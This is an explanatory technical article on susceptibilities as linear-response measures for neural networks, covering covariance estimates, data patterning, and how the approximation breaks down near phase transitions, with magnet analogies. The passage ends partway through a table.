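# Susceptibilities in neural networks: the linear response assumption and its limits near phase transitions in training

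## What a susceptibility is and what linear response assumes

In physics, a susceptibility is how much a measurable property of a material changes per unit of a weak outside influence. The standard example is magnetic susceptibility, the magnetisation a material gains per unit of a weak applied magnetic field. Since 2025, researchers have applied the idea to neural networks. The trained network corresponds to the material, a small change in the training data corresponds to the field, and the measured property is some feature of the network's internal workings.

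If a developer adds a little more of some kind of text, such as computer code, to a language model's training data, which parts of the network change, and by how much? One way to find out is to train a second network on the changed data and compare the two, but this has to be repeated for each kind of text. A susceptibility avoids this retraining because it is a derivative that a researcher can estimate from the existing network. To predict the effect of a real change in the data, the researcher multiplies the derivative by the size of the change. Physicists call this kind of prediction linear response, and it is right only as long as the response stays proportional to the change.

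Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Structural Inference* and tried it on a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with 3 million parameters. Their group, at the research organisation Timaeus, also produced much of the later theory. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) trace the core mathematics to statistical physics and to 1996 work by the statistician Paul Gustafson on how sensitive Bayesian estimates are to single data points.

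### The derivative as a covariance

Write w for the full list of a network's parameters. The loss on one example z, ℓ_z(w), is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network with parameters w gives to the correct answer. L(w) is the average of that loss over the training distribution q. Training produces a single w. The theory works with a probability distribution over all possible w, the posterior, whose density is proportional to

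exp(−nβ·L(w)) · π(w)

where n is the number of training examples, β is a positive number that the researcher chooses, and π is a prior, a weighting of the parameters that comes before any data. The product nβ is the inverse temperature. The larger it is, the more tightly the posterior concentrates on parameters with low loss.

Nobody can sample the whole posterior of a real network, and researchers usually care about one particular network. So Baker and colleagues replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters w\*, which multiplies the density by exp(−(γ/2)·|w − w\*|²). The resulting local posterior is like a cloud of slightly altered copies of one network, densest where the copies perform well. An observable is any function φ(w) of the parameters, and ⟨φ⟩ is its average over the local posterior.

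Now change the data. Let q' be a probe distribution, say pure computer code, and mix a fraction h of it into the training distribution:

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq'

At h = 0.02, code has replaced 2% of the original distribution. Since the loss is an average over data, the new loss is exactly L(w) + h·ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) is the average loss on code minus the average loss on the original data. The response of ⟨φ⟩ then follows in three steps.

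1. Write the average as a ratio, ⟨φ⟩_h = N(h)/Z(h). Here N(h) is the integral of φ(w)·exp(−nβ(L + hΔL))·π(w) over all w, and Z(h) is the same integral without φ.
2. Differentiate both integrals at h = 0. The exponential brings down a factor −nβ·ΔL each time, so N'(0)/Z(0) = −nβ⟨φ·ΔL⟩ and Z'(0)/Z(0) = −nβ⟨ΔL⟩.
3. Apply the quotient rule. The derivative of ⟨φ⟩ is −nβ(⟨φ·ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩), which is −nβ times the covariance of φ and ΔL.

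The susceptibility χ is this derivative divided by nβ, so χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL]. The linear response prediction for a real mixture is therefore

predicted change in ⟨φ⟩ = nβ · χ · h

The covariance is taken over the posterior at h = 0, before the data is changed, so no retraining is necessary. Some networks drawn from this posterior are better at code than others. If those networks also tend to have a higher φ, adding code to the data will shift posterior weight towards them and raise the average of φ, at a rate determined by the covariance. Physicists call this relation between covariance and response the fluctuation–dissipation theorem.

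In practice, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is used to sample from the local posterior. It takes small gradient steps on the loss, with random noise and a pull back towards w\*, and so visits parameter settings roughly in proportion to their posterior weight. The estimate of χ is the negative covariance of φ and ΔL across these samples.

The classical influence function, an older tool for the same job, computes how far the best-fitting parameters move when the data shift. It requires the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Elliott and Murfet show that where this inverse exists, nβ·χ agrees with the influence function to leading order at large nβ. In neural networks, the loss is typically flat along many directions in parameter space, so the matrix has zero eigenvalues and no inverse. The covariance is still defined, and the flat directions contribute most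 to it because the cloud spreads furthest along them.

Linear response can be exact for one observable and wrong for another, even in a one-parameter model where nothing changes abruptly. Suppose the original data give a loss of ½w² and code gives ½(w − a)², so the best settings are 0 and a. Without a prior, the posterior for a mixture with a fraction h of code is a Gaussian centred at ha with variance 1/(nβ). At h = 0, the covariance of w with ΔL is −a/(nβ), so the predicted change in w is ha, which is exact for every h from 0 to 1. The excess loss on the original data, ½w², has zero covariance with ΔL at h = 0 by symmetry, so linear response predicts no change, but the true change is ½h²a².

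### Looking at parts of a network

To ask about a part of the network, Baker and colleagues use an observable tied to that part. Call the part C. It might be one attention head, a unit through which a transformer moves information from one position in a text to another. Split the parameters into v, those inside C, and u, all the rest. The component observable is

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u\*) · [L(w) − L(w\*)]

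The delta function δ fixes every parameter outside C at its trained value, leaving only the rise in loss from varying the parameters in C.

Because φ_C contains a delta function, its susceptibility includes a factor that depends on how much posterior weight lies on the frozen slice. Nobody computes this factor, but it differs only between components and is the same for all data. Researchers therefore estimate χ without it and standardise each component's values across the data, which cancels it. The standardised values show which kinds of text move a component more and which less, but not the absolute size of its response. For component observables, the method is therefore much better at identifying which parts change than at measuring how much they change.

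A probe distribution can be as narrow as a single token (a word or piece of a word) y in its context x, rather than a whole genre of text. The per-token susceptibility is −Cov[φ, ℓ_z − L], with z = (x, y). These values average to zero over the training distribution, and their average over any probe distribution q' is the susceptibility to q'. With values for a large enough sample of tokens, a researcher can compute the response to any mixture of those tokens without sampling again.

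Baker and colleagues also interpret the sign of a susceptibility. If the altered copies of a head that do worse on some token also tend to do worse overall, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. They take this to mean that the head helps to predict that token, or "expresses" it, and they read a positive susceptibility as suppression. This interpretation goes beyond the mathematics. They looked for a simple relation between suppression in this sense and the suppression neurons that other researchers have identified from direct effects on a network's output, but did not find one.

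The response matrix is a table of susceptibilities with components as rows and data points or patterns as columns. (Baker and colleagues swap the rows and columns.) The singular value decomposition breaks the matrix into modes, each of which pairs a group of components with a pattern in the data. In the 3-million-parameter transformer, one mode picked out the heads of a circuit that researchers already knew from other methods. The susceptibility is called the Bayesian influence function (BIF) when the observable is the loss on a single example, instead of a component's excess loss, and the perturbation is extra weight on another example. The matrix then shows how training examples affect one another.

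### The local learning coefficient and the free energy

The choice of excess loss as the observable comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Its central quantity, in the version for a single solution w\*, is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. It describes the volume of parameters near w\* whose loss is within ε of the minimum. In the limit of small ε, this volume shrinks by a factor of 2^λ each time ε halves, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter within the smaller volume. For a single parameter w, λ is 1/2 if the loss is w² and 1/4 if the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near the minimum. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters and a single minimum that is quadratic in every direction has λ = d/2, and neural networks can have a far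 lower λ than this.

Multiplying the posterior average of the excess loss L(w) − L(w\*) by nβ gives an estimate of λ, and the component observable does the same for one component. Baker and colleagues therefore describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. This description is a little loose, because the observable still measures loss on the old data, whereas the LLC of the new problem would use the new data.

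In the well-shaped case, Elliott and Murfet trace the response of the excess loss to two sources: a mismatch between the curvature of the example's loss and that of L, and the third derivatives of L, which make the valley lopsided. The one-parameter model above has neither, so its derivative vanished. The response enters only at order 1/(nβ)², one order later than for an observable such as w.

The LLC also governs how the posterior divides its weight between competing solutions. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of the region's total posterior weight before normalisation, so the region with the lower F dominates. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use Watanabe's expansion for a region around w\* at β = 1:

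F ≈ n·L(w\*) + λ·log n

with corrections that grow no faster than log log n. Loss counts in proportion to n and the LLC only in proportion to log n. If two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ, and by a lot: a gap of 1 in λ at a million examples is a factor of about a million in posterior weight, before the corrections.

### Running the matrix backwards

Reading the response matrix forwards, from data to internal change, is interpretability. Wang and Murfet turn it round. They start from a wanted internal change dμ, a list of target shifts in the posterior averages of the observables, and look for the change in data that should produce it. They call this patterning, and its basic equation is

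dh = χ⁺ dμ

where dh is the list of fractions by which to shift the data towards each probe and χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the response matrix. The pseudo-inverse is the ordinary inverse when there is one. Otherwise it gives the smallest change in data that comes as close as possible to the target. Wang and Murfet leave out the inverse temperature. With the normalisation above, the right-hand side needs a further factor of 1/(nβ).

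Suppose there are two heads, A and B, and two kinds of text, code and legal, and that nβ·χ has the rows (2, 1) for A and (1, 3) for B. A shift of h towards code then raises A's average by 2h and B's by h. The developer wants to raise A's average by 0.05 and leave B's unchanged. Inverting the matrix gives dh = (0.03, −0.01), which means 3% more code and 1% less legal text. As a check, A changes by 2(0.03) − 0.01 = 0.05, and B by 0.03 − 3(0.01) = 0.

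Suppose instead that the two heads respond almost alike, with rows (2, 1) and (2, 1.1). The same target then needs dh = (0.275, −0.5), which is 27.5% more code and 50% less legal text. The algebra still holds, but we shouldn't expect a derivative at zero to describe a change that large. The change is large because the matrix barely responds in one direction. The singular value for that direction is small, and the inverse divides by it, which also magnifies estimation errors. Elliott and Murfet recommend a damped inverse, which replaces 1/σ for each singular value σ by σ/(σ² + r) with a small constant r. Damping keeps the prescribed change in data modest but misses part of the target.

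### What is exact and what is assumed

The covariance identity is exact at every mixture, not only at h = 0, provided one takes the covariance under the posterior for that mixture. The true change in ⟨φ⟩ between 0 and h is therefore −nβ times the integral of Cov[φ, ΔL] from 0 to h. Linear response replaces the covariance throughout this integral with its value at h = 0. Anyone who uses a susceptibility to predict or steer a real network makes this approximation, and usually others.

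**The perturbation is small.** The next term in the expansion is (nβh)²/2 times a third-order cumulant, which measures how the covariance changes as the data shift. Whether a perturbation is small therefore depends on h together with nβ and on how much ΔL varies across the cloud. A mixture of 1% could be within the linear range at one inverse temperature and far outside it at another. Elliott and Murfet state that the approximation is valid only for small perturbations and treat the strength as something to tune by trial. Experiments so far have used fairly large perturbations. Wang and Murfet multiplied the weight of some tokens by 0, 2 or 4, and when one of their interventions in a bracket-matching task moved the LLCs in an unexpected way, they suggested that its finite size might be the reason.

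**The posterior stays in one region.** A local posterior is restricted by construction to the region around w\*. If a change in the data made an entirely different solution better, the global posterior would shift its weight to that solution, but the shift would not be visible in samples taken around w\*. Elliott and Murfet acknowledge this restriction in a footnote and compare it to a simulated magnet. Below the magnet's critical temperature, the simulation gets stuck with all its spins pointing one way, so its samples lack the fluctuations that would reveal the other state.

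**Training lands where the posterior predicts.** Developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which follows one path downhill and does not sample from a posterior. Wang and Murfet write that the correspondence between training and the posterior has some theoretical and empirical support but "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and they offer their own retraining results as further evidence for it. A smaller gap between theory and practice is that the theory takes w\* to be a true local minimum of the loss, whereas a real training run need not stop at one.

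**Predicting a new training run assumes that a response measured at one checkpoint applies at another.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network from some moment in training. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities on trained networks, then trained new ones from scratch on the altered data. The derivative describes the region around the trained network, but most of a new run takes place elsewhere, including early stages when the heads in question do not yet do anything in particular. The interventions often worked in the predicted direction, which is encouraging, but the identity alone gives no reason to expect this.

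The value of χ is itself an estimate. Baker and colleagues name the quality of the sampling as the main limitation of their method, because the effect of SGLD's settings on the estimates is poorly understood and successive samples are correlated. The method also requires a separate sampling run for every component, which is the main obstacle to using it on larger models.

### What the consistency theorem covers

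One part of the estimation problem is that the definition of χ uses the loss over the true data distribution, which is unknown, while any computation uses a finite dataset. *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that the finite-data version of χ is consistent, meaning that its difference from the true value goes to zero in probability as the data grow. Under a somewhat stronger condition, the paper also proves that it is asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its average error goes to zero. The proof does not require an invertible matrix of second derivatives, so it applies to degenerate models such as neural networks. For component observables, the result covers the version of χ without the uncomputed factor.

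The first condition is that the inverse temperature nβ goes to infinity while β itself goes to zero; β = 1/log n, a common choice in singular learning theory, satisfies both requirements. The model must be analytic in its parameters, which must lie in a bounded region. The loss and the perturbation need finite fourth moments, so that extreme examples do not dominate. The random quantities that define the observable must have a mean square of at most a constant times the size of their mean. Finally, the samples must be exact draws from the posterior, which SGLD does not provide, and Elliott and Murfet do not account for its errors.

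The theorem does not cover finite h, because both the estimate and its target are covariances at h = 0. Enough data gives the correct slope of the response curve at h = 0, but any behaviour is still possible at larger h, including a sudden jump. Even for small h, the theorem as stated may not be enough. It bounds the absolute error in χ, but χ itself shrinks as nβ grows, roughly like 1/(nβ) or faster in the well-shaped case, and the prediction multiplies it by nβ again. An absolute error that vanishes could therefore still be large relative to the predicted response.

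### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Linear response is most likely to fail near a phase transition, a qualitative change in where the posterior is concentrated or where the training run is. A transition is first-order if the posterior or the run jumps between separate regions, and continuous if a single region changes shape. The literature on neural networks uses "phase transition" for changes along three axes, and a result about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

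The sample size n can vary while the kind of data stays the same. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher per example than a complex one, but an LLC lower by 10. By the free energy formula, the simple solution dominates as long as 0.001·n is less than 10·log n, which holds up to about 117,000 examples. By 130,000 examples, the complex solution outweighs the simple one by a factor of roughly 200,000.

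A phase transition can also occur when n stays fixed and the data mixture h varies. Changing h changes the loss of each solution and can change its LLC. If the free energies of two solutions cross at some h, the posterior moves from one to the other around that point. Because a susceptibility is a derivative in h, this kind of transition is the one directly relevant to the linear range.

The third axis is training time. During a single run, with the data distribution held constant, a network can acquire a new ability within a short stretch of steps, as small transformers do when they form the circuit for continuing repeated sequences. The definition of such an event doesn't involve the posterior. Researchers connect the two by placing a local posterior around successive checkpoints, which relies on the same unproven match between gradient descent and the posterior. A network may go through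 several abrupt changes and still reach a final state that responds smoothly to new data, or it may train smoothly and end at a point where a slightly different data mixture would have led to a different solution.

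## A magnet near its critical temperature

The magnet behind the word "susceptibility" also shows how linear response fails at a continuous transition, and one version of it is simple enough to solve by hand. Physicists model a magnet as N spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). The spins tend to align with one another, and heat disturbs them. In the mean-field model, or Curie–Weiss model, every spin interacts equally with every other, so each responds only to the average of all the spins, the magnetisation m. In a large magnet, m solves

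m = tanh(Km + h)

where K is the coupling between the spins and h the applied field, both in units of temperature. Cooling the magnet raises K. The function tanh is close to its argument when the argument is small, and it levels off at −1 and 1. The critical temperature corresponds to K = 1. Without a field, a hotter magnet (K < 1) has m = 0, while in a colder one (K > 1) the spins align on their own. As before, h is the size of the perturbation.

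### The slope grows as its range shrinks

Differentiating the equation at h = 0 gives a slope of 1/(1 − K) for K < 1. This comes from feedback between the spins. A weak field h aligns them slightly, and their alignment acts on the other spins like an extra field Kh. That extra field aligns the spins further, which adds a field K²h, and so on. The fields sum to h(1 + K + K² + …) = h/(1 − K).

At K = 0.9 the slope is 10. Linear response then predicts m = 0.1 for a field of 0.01, and the true value is 0.097. For a field of 0.1 it predicts m = 1.0, with every spin aligned, but the true value is about 0.50. The feedback weakens as m grows, because a spin that already points up can't turn any further. For small m the equation is approximately

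(1 − K)m + m³/3 = h

and linear response keeps only the first term. As a fraction of the true m, the prediction is too high by m²/(3(1 − K)). At K = 0.9 this error reaches 10% at a field of about 0.019. At K = 0.99 it does so at about 0.0006. The slope has become ten times steeper, but the linear range is some thirty times shorter, so the largest magnetisation that linear response can predict to within 10% has fallen too, from 0.17 to 0.055.

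*Curie-Weiss magnet* (Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski, 2013) expresses the same scaling as a limiting field of (2/3)·|t|^(3/2), where t is the relative distance from the critical temperature. A field is weak only if it is far below this limit. At K = 0.9 the limit is about 0.025, so h = 0.1 was a strong field.

At K = 1 the first term vanishes, leaving m³/3 = h, so m is about the cube root of 3h and the slope at zero field is infinite. Increasing the field eightfold, from 0.001 to 0.008, only doubles the magnetisation, from about 0.14 to 0.28. The response is therefore not proportional to the field, however weak the field is. As Kochmański and colleagues put it, at the critical temperature "all magnetic fields are strong". The cube root comes from the mean-field model, which gives the right answer for Ising magnets (grids of spins that interact with their neighbours) only in high dimensions,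 according to *Lee-Yang theory of the Curie-Weiss model and its rare fluctuations* (2020). In two or three dimensions the power is different, but the slope still diverges.

### A finite magnet has a steep slope, not an infinite one

With a finite number of spins, the average magnetisation is a ratio of two finite sums of exponentials in h, which is a smooth function at every temperature. Its slope at h = 0 is the variance of the total spin divided by N. (The observable and the perturbation are both the total spin here, so the covariance becomes a variance.)

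Well above the critical temperature (K < 1), the total spin typically strays from zero by about √N, so the slope does not depend much on N. At K = 1, the probability of a small magnetisation m is roughly proportional to

exp(−N·(m⁴/12 − hm))

At the critical temperature, the quadratic term that usually holds m near zero vanishes, leaving a quartic term that is much flatter around zero. The total spin therefore fluctuates by about N^(3/4), a result that *Quenched central limit theorems for the Ising model on random graphs* (2014) restates for the Curie–Weiss model. The slope then grows as √N, the order that *Ising model with Curie-Weiss perturbation* (2021) also gives, and calculating it from the quartic distribution gives about 1.17·√N. The response is close to linear only while h·N^(3/4) is well below 1. Increasing the number of spins from 10,000 to a million raises the slope from about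 117 to about 1,170 and shrinks the linear range of h from order 0.001 to order 0.00003.

Colonna-Romano, Gould and Klein (2014), in *Anomalous mean-field behavior of the fully connected Ising model*, found that the distribution of the magnetisation at the critical temperature stays non-Gaussian even when the number of spins is large. In simulations for *Large-deviation tails of critical order-parameter distributions* (2026), the distribution in a closely related model followed the quartic form over the whole range the data could resolve.

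The susceptibility measured in a finite system is therefore always finite, though it may be large, and its value does not show how far the estimate can be trusted. Computing the next term of the expansion, which involves the third-order cumulant, does not help in this magnet because that term is exactly zero at h = 0, where up and down are equivalent. The first correction comes from the fourth-order cumulant, which is harder to estimate from samples. It is more practical to repeat the measurement at a different N and see whether the slope changes.

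### The same thing in a loss function

The exponent above has the same form as a posterior's, with N in place of nβ and m⁴/12 in place of the loss. The following example is an original, unpublished calculation from the definitions in the previous section.

In a one-parameter example, the loss is w⁴/4, nβ = 10,000, there is no prior term, and the new data add a tilt −hw. The posterior density is then proportional to exp(−10,000·(w⁴/4 − hw)). At h = 0 the variance of w is 0.676/√(nβ), or about 0.0068. Multiplying this by nβ gives the slope of the mean of w with respect to h, which is about 68, so the linear prediction for h = 0.1 is about 6.8. The tilted loss has its minimum where w³ = h, which is only 0.46 at h = 0.1. With the loss w²/2, the slope would be 1 and the linear prediction would be exact.

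| Tilt h | Linear response prediction for the average of w | True posterior average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0068 | 0.0068 |
| 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.062 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 0.46 |

The linear range is of order (nβ)^(−3/4), which is 0.001 here. It shrinks as nβ grows, and at nβ = 1,000,000 it is about 0.00003, while the slope is about 680. The susceptibility χ, which leaves out the factor nβ, falls from 0.0068 to 0.00068, so a researcher who tracked only χ would see it fall as the linear range shrank.

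Linear response is no more accurate for the excess loss than for w. It predicts no change, as it did for the quadratic loss in the previous section, but at h = 0.1 the posterior average of the excess loss has risen from 0.000025 to about 0.012, a factor of more than 400.

Flat directions contribute most to the covariance, but the quartic example shows that such a direction can have a very large derivative that predicts the response only over a very short range. How much this matters in a real network depends on how flat its directions are. At nβ = 10,000, even a modest quadratic term in the loss, with a curvature well above 0.01, would dominate the quartic term and lengthen the range. The Gaussian pull towards the trained parameters also adds a curvature of γ/(nβ), which makes the local posterior respond more gently, though this is partly an effect of the researcher's choice of γ.

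### Jumps below the critical temperature

Below the critical temperature, a magnet can change state without a large slope beforehand. At K = 1.5 and zero field, the equation has stable solutions at m = 0.86 and m = −0.86, and an unstable one at zero. The free energy, as a function of m, has equally deep minima at the two stable solutions. Any positive field makes the positive minimum deeper, so the equilibrium magnetisation jumps from −0.86 to 0.86 as the field increases through zero. This is a first-order transition in h, although the same magnet has a continuous transition when the temperature is varied at zero field.

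A magnet that starts in the negative valley does not follow the jump immediately, because that valley is still a local minimum at small positive fields and a large magnet can stay in it for a very long time. Physicists call such a state metastable. Kochmański and colleagues discard these solutions because they are not the true equilibrium, while *Chains of Mean Field Models* (2011) follows them to the spinodal point, where the valley disappears. At K = 1.5, this happens at a field of about 0.21. The magnetisation has risen only to −0.58 by then, and it jumps to 0.92. If the field is then lowered, the magnet stays in the positive valley until the field reaches −0.21. The magnetisation at a given field therefore depends on the field's history, which is called hysteresis.

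At zero field, the slope in the negative valley is 0.43, smaller than that of a magnet with no coupling. For a field of 0.01, linear response predicts a magnetisation of −0.854. This is almost exactly right for a magnet that stays in the valley, but it has the wrong sign for one that reaches equilibrium, where the magnetisation is 0.863. At a field of 0.2, just before the valley disappears, the slope within it is about 4.4, ten times its value at zero field. The slope can therefore be used to detect that the valley is about to vanish, but only late, and it can't be used to detect the point at which the other valley becomes deeper.

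### Finding a wall from covariances

Elliott and Murfet used a two-dimensional Ising magnet to test whether susceptibilities can reveal internal structure. Each spin interacts only with its four neighbours on a 20×20 grid whose opposite edges are joined. They removed a column of spins down the middle to make a wall with a one-site gap, and chose one spin in the left half as a probe. For each inverse temperature β they tested, they used 20,000 samples to estimate the covariance between the probe and the total spin of each half. On an infinite grid without a wall, the critical value of β is about 0.4407.

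At β below about 0.2, the spins are almost independent and both covariances are small. Around β = 0.35, the probe's covariance with its own half is more than 25 times its covariance with the other half, so the wall is easy to detect. Near the critical value, both covariances are large and the susceptibility is at its strongest, but the ratio of the covariances falls towards 1, so the susceptibility gives almost no information about which side of the wall the probe is on. This happens because the correlation length, the distance over which spins noticeably affect one another, has grown to the size of the grid, and spins across the whole magnet tend to point the same way.

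The contrast may not be due entirely to the wall, and its loss may not be due entirely to the gap. Opposite edges are joined, so the two halves also touch along an edge with no wall. Elliott and Murfet consider this route weak at moderate β because it is longer, but near the critical point its length no longer weakens it much.

Their second experiment looks more favourable to the method. They removed the spins along the outer edges so that the grid doesn't wrap around, and divided it into an open region A on the left and two regions on the right, B above and C below, with a wall between them. They placed two probes in each region and estimated the covariances at β = 0.44, very close to the critical value.

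| Probe | Covariance with A | Covariance with B | Covariance with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper part of A | 25–41 | about 15 | about 3 |
| Lower part of A | 25–41 | about 4 | about 13 |
| B | 11–16 | 25–41 | 0–1 |
| C | 11–16 | 0–1 | 25–41 |

Every probe has its largest covariance with its own region, and B and C have almost none with each other. The table also shows which of the probes in A is nearer the top. So being at the textbook critical value does not by itself ruin the method. Removing the edges and the wall leaves many spins with fewer neighbours, which makes the grid harder to magnetise, so its crossover probably comes at a somewhat higher β than 0.44. The correlations would then still be short enough for the wall to block them. Elliott and Murfet show this matrix at only one temperature, so we can't tell from this experiment at what temperature the pattern would blur.

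Above the critical β, both covariances in the first experiment drop sharply, only because the simulation gets stuck in one valley. A small susceptibility can therefore mean either that the magnet barely responds or that the sampler has not found the state the magnet would move to.

A network near such a point might show strong responses in every component at once. A researcher could easily miss this, because the usual step of standardising each component's values in the response matrix removes their overall size. The standardised data would still show the loss of contrast, but not the growth in responses that explains it.

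### Van Kampen's objection

In 1971, the physicist Nico van Kampen published "The Case Against Linear Response Theory", in which he raised an objection that applies even far from any phase transition. The standard derivation starts from the particles' equations of motion, adds a weak force and keeps only the first-order change. But the particles move chaotically, so a small change to one path grows exponentially. If the gap between two paths doubles every microsecond, it grows by a factor of 2^1000 in a millisecond, unless it first becomes too large for the first-order treatment to apply. By this argument, linear response should hold only for extremely weak forces or very short times. However, Ohm's law, by which current is proportional to voltage, holds for hours at everyday voltages.

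*Electronic Transport in Metallic Systems and Generalized Kinetic Equations* (2011) points out that Van Kampen disputed the logic more than the results. Proportionality in a wire comes from averaging over many paths, not from each path deviating in proportion to the force.

The standard reply, which goes back to Ryogo Kubo, is that chaos mixes the paths and so stabilises their distribution. An average over many paths can therefore respond smoothly even though single paths do not. *Fluctuation-Dissipation* (2008) resolves the paradox by noting that van Kampen considered single paths, whereas the theory concerns averages. *Steady-State Electrical Conduction in the Periodic Lorentz Gas* gives a counterexample, a model in which nearby paths separate exponentially but linear response provably holds. The reply requires correlations to decay fast enough over time, and *Response theory* (2020) stresses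 that response theory itself cannot prove that they do.

The chaos argument does not apply to the derivative used for neural networks. That derivative measures how the posterior distribution changes when the data change, and its derivation does not involve paths or time. Van Kampen's logical objection still applies, because a formula for the coefficient does not explain why the response should be proportional over a useful range. In a large magnet at K = 1, the formula is correct but the range is almost zero.

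*Miniatures on Open Quantum Systems* (2026) reduces the mathematical problem behind the objection to whether one may exchange two limits, force going to zero and time going to infinity. The magnet has a static version of this problem, in which the limits are field going to zero and size going to infinity. At K = 1, a magnet of fixed size has a finite slope as the field goes to zero, but an infinite magnet at a fixed field obeys the cube-root law. At K = 1.5, the average magnetisation is 0 if the field goes to zero first, but 0.86 if the size goes to infinity first with a positive field. In a network, nβ plays the role of size, so a derivative at h = 0 and a large-nβ approximation at fixed h can give quite different results for the same change in data.

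Time matters for the estimate because SGLD has to run long enough for its samples to become independent, and this kind of sampling slows down near a critical point. Time also matters for training. *Relaxation of finite perturbations* notes that van Kampen's objection remains relevant to numerical computations of the response. The objection could apply in its original form if someone differentiated the outcome of a single long training run with respect to its data, without averaging over runs.

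## Two competing solutions in one posterior

In a cold magnet, even a very weak field determines which of the two valleys holds the equilibrium state. A neural network's posterior is similar when two separate regions of parameter space, U and V, contain solutions that fit the data about equally well. One region might hold networks that apply a general rule, and the other networks that have memorised the training examples. This case is simple enough that we can calculate the full response to a change in the data and compare it with the linear prediction.

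### Splitting the covariance

Let π_U and π_V be the shares of posterior weight in the two regions (unrelated to the prior π). Suppose almost no weight lies elsewhere, so π_U + π_V = 1. Within each region, let φ_U and φ_V be the averages of the observable φ, ΔL_U and ΔL_V the averages of ΔL, and Cov_U and Cov_V the covariances of φ with ΔL. The covariance over the whole posterior then follows in three steps.

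1. Any average over the posterior is a weighted average over the regions, so ⟨φ⟩ = π_U·φ_U + π_V·φ_V. The same holds for ΔL and for the product φ·ΔL.
2. Within U, the average of the product is Cov_U + φ_U·ΔL_U, by the definition of a covariance. The same holds within V.
3. Subtract ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ from ⟨φ·ΔL⟩. The terms that contain only regional averages collapse into a single product of differences.

The result is

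Cov[φ, ΔL] = π_U·Cov_U + π_V·Cov_V + π_U·π_V·(φ_V − φ_U)·(ΔL_V − ΔL_U)

This is the law of total covariance. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Bayesian influence function, with losses on single examples in place of φ and ΔL. The first two terms, the within-region part, describe how the network adjusts while it stays the same kind of solution. The last term, the between-region part, describes posterior weight moving from one solution to the other. It is zero if the two regions have the same average φ or the same average ΔL.

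The within-region and between-region parts of the derivative depend differently on the inverse temperature. In the well-shaped case, each cloud of parameters contracts, so the within-region covariances shrink at least as fast as 1/(nβ), while the gaps between the regions stay roughly fixed. After multiplication by nβ, the within-region part therefore levels off or falls, and the between-region part at equal weights grows in proportion to nβ. For example, the magnet at K = 1.5 has a slope of 0.43 at zero field within one valley, but averaging over both valleys gives a slope of N·m², or about 7,400 for 10,000 spins.

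In a response matrix, each entry of the between-region part is the gap in one observable times the gap in one data point's loss, times the common factor π_U·π_V, so this part has only one mode. When U and V have nearly equal weights, that mode would be much larger than the others, and the matrix would mostly describe how U and V differ. A dominant first mode is weak evidence of a transition, though, because Wang and Murfet found one when sampling around a single trained network. In the small language model they studied, the first principal component accounted for about 96% of the variance between tokens.

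### When influence changes sign or peaks

From this decomposition, Lee and colleagues predict that influence can change sign during learning and that it can peak at a transition. They have in mind a posterior whose weight moves from U to V as data accumulate. Call the within-region covariances of two examples' losses C_U and C_V, and the product of the two loss gaps B. The total covariance is then

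C = π_U·C_U + π_V·C_V + π_U·π_V·B

and it runs from C_U to C_V as π_V goes from 0 to 1. The influence is minus this covariance, so a negative influence means that extra weight on one example lowers the loss on the other.

If C_U and C_V have opposite signs, the total crosses zero exactly once as weight moves from U to V, and the new sign is permanent. An example that helped the network under the old solution then hurts it under the new one. If C_U and C_V have the same sign, the total can change sign only temporarily, and does so exactly when B has the opposite sign and |B| exceeds (√|C_U| + √|C_V|)². This threshold is four times the within-region covariance when C_U and C_V are equal. Suppose both are 0.02 and B is −0.2, because V is better on one example and worse on the other. The examples help each other until V holds about 11% of the weight, hurt each other until it holds about 89%,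 and then help each other again.

The between-region term is always largest in size at equal weights, where π_U·π_V reaches its maximum of 1/4. Lee and colleagues are careful to say that this produces a peak in the total influence only "under some conditions". From the formula, the total has a turning point between the two ends only if |B| is larger than |C_V − C_U|, and the turning point lies at

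π_V = 1/2 + (C_V − C_U)/(2B)

The maximum falls at equal weights only when the within-region covariances are equal. With C_U = 0.02, C_V = 0.06 and B = 0.1, it falls at π_V = 0.7 and reaches 0.069, only slightly above the final value of 0.06. Someone using this peak to locate the transition might miss it, and would otherwise place it late.

C_U and C_V shrink as data accumulate but B does not, so peaks become more likely at large n for any pair of examples on which the two solutions differ in loss. Lee and colleagues point out that the highest peaks then identify the examples on which the solutions differ most. The peaks can also be narrow. In the earlier free energy example, the two solutions cross at about 117,000 training examples, and the complex one goes from 10% to 90% of the weight over about 4,800 examples. Measurements spaced 10,000 examples apart could therefore miss the peak.

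### The response to a finite change

For a finite change in the data we need the weights themselves. The weight of V is proportional to the integral of exp(−nβ(L + hΔL)) over V, weighted by the prior, and likewise for U. Taking the logarithm of the ratio and differentiating with respect to h gives nβ·(ΔL_U − ΔL_V). Call this difference Δ. It measures how much more the new data favour V, in units of loss per example. If Δ hardly changes with h, then

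log odds of V at h = log odds of V at 0 + nβ·Δ·h

and π_V follows an S-shaped curve, the logistic function of the log odds. The slope of that curve is nβ·Δ·π_U·π_V, which is the between-region part of the derivative again. The formula leaves out the spread of ΔL within each region. The first correction to the log odds is (nβh)²/2 times the difference between the two regions' variances of ΔL, so the formula is good when that product is small.

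The following calculation is original and unpublished. Let nβ = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, and let φ be 0 throughout U and 1 throughout V, so its average is the weight of V. A mixture of h = 0.1 shifts the log odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

| Mixture h | Predicted change from equal weights | True change | Predicted change from V at 0.1% | True change |
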